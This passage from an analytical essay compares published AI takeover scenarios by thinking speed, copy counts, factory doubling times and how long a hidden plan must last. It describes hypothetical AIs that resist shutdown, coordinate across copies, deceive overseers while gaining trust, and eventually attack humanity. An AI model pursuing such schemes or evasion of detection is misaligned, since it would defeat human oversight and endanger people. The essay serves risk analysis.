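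| 2029 | The United States and China replace their AIs with a joint one, Consensus-1 | Diplomacy and construction |
| Early 2030 | The robot economy spreads into areas where people live | Construction |
| Mid-2030 | Consensus-1 attacks, and most people die within hours | A prepared action |

Kokotajlo and colleagues write that at 50 times human speed "a year passes every week" for the copies. This is right for non-stop thought, since a year divided by 50 is 7.3 days. Counted in human office hours, each copy gets through about four years of work a week.

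The speed of 50 times a human's in "AI 2027" is plausible. Its chart of Agent-3 and Agent-4 sets human thought at ten words a second, which is faster than Steinhardt's figure, so 50 times human speed is 500 words, or about 670 tokens, a second. OpenAI already offers some customers up to 750 tokens a second. By mid-2028, the scenario assumes an average of 200 times human speed, or about 2,700 tokens a second, so that a century passes inside the group of copies in six months.

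In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, research doesn't speed up in proportion to the amount of thinking the AIs do. The 300,000 copies of Agent-4 do as much thinking as 15 million people who never rest, but they make research only about 50 times faster because they have to wait for processors to run their experiments. Agent-4's predecessor, Agent-3, provides the equivalent of 50,000 of the best programmers, each sped up 30 times, and makes research only four times faster.

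The race ending takes 34 months, from the start of September 2027 to the end of June 2030. Suppose, generously, that the AI spends the first four months only thinking and the other 30 only waiting. At 50 times human speed, it would do nearly 17 years of human thinking in those four months, so its speed matters a great deal for how far it gets by the end of 2027. But doubling that speed would save only two of the 34 months, and no speed could save more than four.

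One part of the plot might fit in a single run. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect Agent-4 to be able to replace a team of 200 top experts for a month, and they think an AI that capable could probably take partial control of some of the computers it runs on. The team would work 33,400 human-hours in that month. One copy working 50 times as fast as a human (*k* = 50) would take about 28 days to do the same work, and 200 copies would take a little over three hours if the work divided perfectly.

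The rest of the plot can't happen within one run, or even within one model, because the aim has to pass from Agent-4 to Agent-5, and then into Consensus-1 as part of a bargain with a Chinese AI. In the story, the copies of Agent-4 try to preserve the group, but a single copy doesn't care whether it is shut down. Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore assume the kind of goal that Matt doubted a model would have, one shared by thousands of instances.

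In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and OpenBrain locks the shared memory of Agent-4's copies, so they have to message one another in English. Researchers then question isolated copies about their past work. The copies can't agree on a detailed story and contradict one another, which helps give OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

### How quickly machines can build machines

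Sable's generators double in an hour, while the robot economy in *AI 2027* would double in about a year if it had to supply itself. Doubling time accounts for much of the difference between a fast takeover and a slow one. Growing a thousandfold takes about ten doublings, which is about ten hours at Sable's rate and ten years at the *AI 2027* rate.

Kokotajlo and colleagues chose their figure by comparing several cases. The world economy doubles about every 20 years. A modern car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year, and some plants and insects double in weeks. They think a robot economy might eventually double much faster than once a year, but they admit this is hard to predict, like asking the inventors of the steam engine when a car factory would exist and how fast it would work.

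An AI that thinks faster might design better factories sooner, shortening the doubling time in later rounds. But the first round uses existing machines, materials and workers. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, people do much of the early building, following instructions Agent-5 sends through their phones and glasses. They expect trade with the ordinary economy to help most while the robot economy is small.

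### Byrnes's shorter route

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, expects a much more sudden change. He thinks that language models will never become superintelligent, but that someone will eventually discover a different kind of AI that learns more like the human brain. The post's subtitle, "Brain in a box in a basement", refers to the old idea that a small team could build a superintelligence with very little computing power.

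Most of his numbers describe how long people would take to build such a system. He guesses that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take up to 30 person-years of research, which a team of 15 could finish in two years. Training a system from scratch to adult human level might take a couple of weeks. He estimates that the whole change would take between zero and two years, and he doesn't rule out that a single training run could take a system from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent within a week. He says that the same step takes millions of person-years of research in *AI 2027*.

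A short development period leaves people less time to prepare, but it doesn't mean the takeover plan itself is short. Byrnes says the system would do months or years of thinking in a day, so *k* would be between about 60 and several hundred. He also imagines a very large number of instances, comparing them to a million fast copies of the mathematician John von Neumann that can read one another's minds.

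He argues that the first such system would almost certainly gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could crush or win over all its competitors if it chose to. His argument rests on what he calls free energy, which is any opportunity to gain power that nobody has used yet, such as computers that nobody has secured or hacked. A sudden jump in ability would make huge numbers of these opportunities available at once, and he expects something to use them up within months. He thinks releasing weaker systems first wouldn't help, because at least one step on the way to superintelligence would still be large enough to overwhelm everything before it.

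An AI that had beaten its competitors would still need electricity and new chips. Byrnes mentions a story in which AIs gain influence first, and the world then builds chips and robots for a few decades before the AIs turn on people. He believes AIs could manage without people after very little preparation, especially if enough chips already existed to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs. He doesn't think it matters much which story is right, since both end badly, but the wait would be decades in the first and perhaps months in the second. He argues elsewhere for the shorter wait.

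Byrnes's timeline also depends on an AI that nobody has built. It is little help in estimating how soon a language-model agent could carry out a plan, and he wouldn't expect one to do so at all.

### The four scenarios compared

| Scenario | Speed multiple | Thinking time | Waiting time | Number of instances | Could one run hold it all? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter | 1,000,000 | Under an hour for a century of thought | About a week, up to the first delivery | One mind | Yes, up to the first delivery |
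| Sable | About 30 per chip | 16 hours on the first night | No dates in The Spectator's outline, but it includes recruiting people and setting up a laboratory | One system on 200,000 chips at first | The first night, and more only if the system keeps its memory and goal |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | 50, later 200 | At most 4 months | At least 30 months | 300,000 copies, later 400,000 | No, because the goal passes through several systems |
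| Byrnes | About 60 to several hundred | Days to learn a new field | Months, or decades if the AI needs people to build more chips and robots | He imagines about a million | Possibly, if the AI needs little preparation |

The speeds differ by a factor of more than 30,000, but they don't explain why some waiting times are longer than others. Sable and Agent-4 think at similar speeds per copy, and Yudkowsky's plan is the shortest mainly because its first goal is a single delivery.

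Three of the four scenarios also rely on very many instances. Sable can explore so many ideas in a night, and Agent-5 can advise a whole government, mainly because so many copies are running. In its summary, AI Frontiers lists copying, fast thought and round-the-clock work as advantages, and says Yudkowsky and Soares think even an AI about as clever as a "moderately genius human" would win with these advantages.

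### Whether the waits would protect people

Critics of these stories think factories and people would determine how fast a takeover could happen. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told The Spectator that the Sable story was "crap". He says that deploying robots takes much longer than anyone imagines, and points out that self-driving cars were supposed to be everywhere by 2020. He thinks people would have time to stop a hostile AI. He also doubts that AI can think or have goals of its own, an objection that would apply to a plan of any length.

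Brooks's point about robots is a serious problem for the dates in *AI 2027*. During 2028, Agent-5 has to turn the first special economic zones into an industry that makes a million robots a month. If everything after December 2027 took five times as long as in the story, the takeover would come in 2040 instead of 2030, no matter how fast the AI thought.

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control, two and a half years before the attack. By then Agent-5 is advising the officials who would have to stop it. It could perhaps stage a coup at once, but people could still switch it off, so it prefers to wait. It cares much more about reliability than speed, because it would lose almost nothing by waiting a few years and could lose everything in a failed attempt. Slower factories would therefore delay the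 attack without giving people back their control.

Waiting even helps Agent-5 and Consensus-1, because people trust them more each week that nothing goes wrong. An AI whose preparations look useful doesn't have to finish before anyone tries to stop it, as a network intruder does. People in the story approve the factories, pay for them and take jobs in them.

In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models in an operation whose active part takes under two hours, but they have been infiltrating the company in various ways for years. The theft's duration greatly understates how long the plan took.

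In their online supplement *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that extra time matters, "but only if humanity uses it to change its course". Their examples include requiring laboratories that make DNA to check their orders for anything known to be dangerous, and greatly improving internet security. Such measures could make an AI wait longer or block some of its routes to takeover.

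In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a takeover in which most of the time passes beforehand, while people hand work over to AIs. In the scenario he considers most likely, before anything goes wrong, companies have already given AIs the work of running factories, data centres and investment firms, writing most code and monitoring other AIs, all for ordinary commercial reasons. He notes that if AI's economic impact doubled every year, it could grow from billions of dollars to trillions in about ten years. If many of these systems then turned against people at the same time, they would already control much of what a takeover needs.

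In that scenario, *E* could be close to zero after the AIs turn against humans, even though the world took a decade to reach that point. No AI had to plan the decade, keep a secret through it or stay in one run. Christiano says a single AI scheming to outmaneuver everyone is possible, but he thinks the greater risk comes from many systems failing together, because their training could give them the same motives. His argument therefore also requires instances to share a goal, but they wouldn't need to have held it throughout the decade.

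These replies show that long waits don't guarantee safety, but they also make speed less important, since a slow AI can wait for years just as well as a fast one. Speed would still help an AI get ahead of its rivals, as Agent-4 does, or give better advice than the people around it.

A hidden plan is also more likely to be discovered and stopped the longer it lasts. If people had a 2% chance each month of finding convincing evidence and acting on it, a secret plan would survive 34 months about half the time, while Yudkowsky's one-week plan would survive more than 99% of the time. The 2% is invented, and the chance might fall as people came to trust the AI, as happens in the race ending of *AI 2027*. It might also be much higher at first. In *AI 2027*, researchers catch Agent-4 in the same month that it appears, and the two endings diverge when a committee votes 6–4 to continue in one and 6–4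 to slow down in the other.
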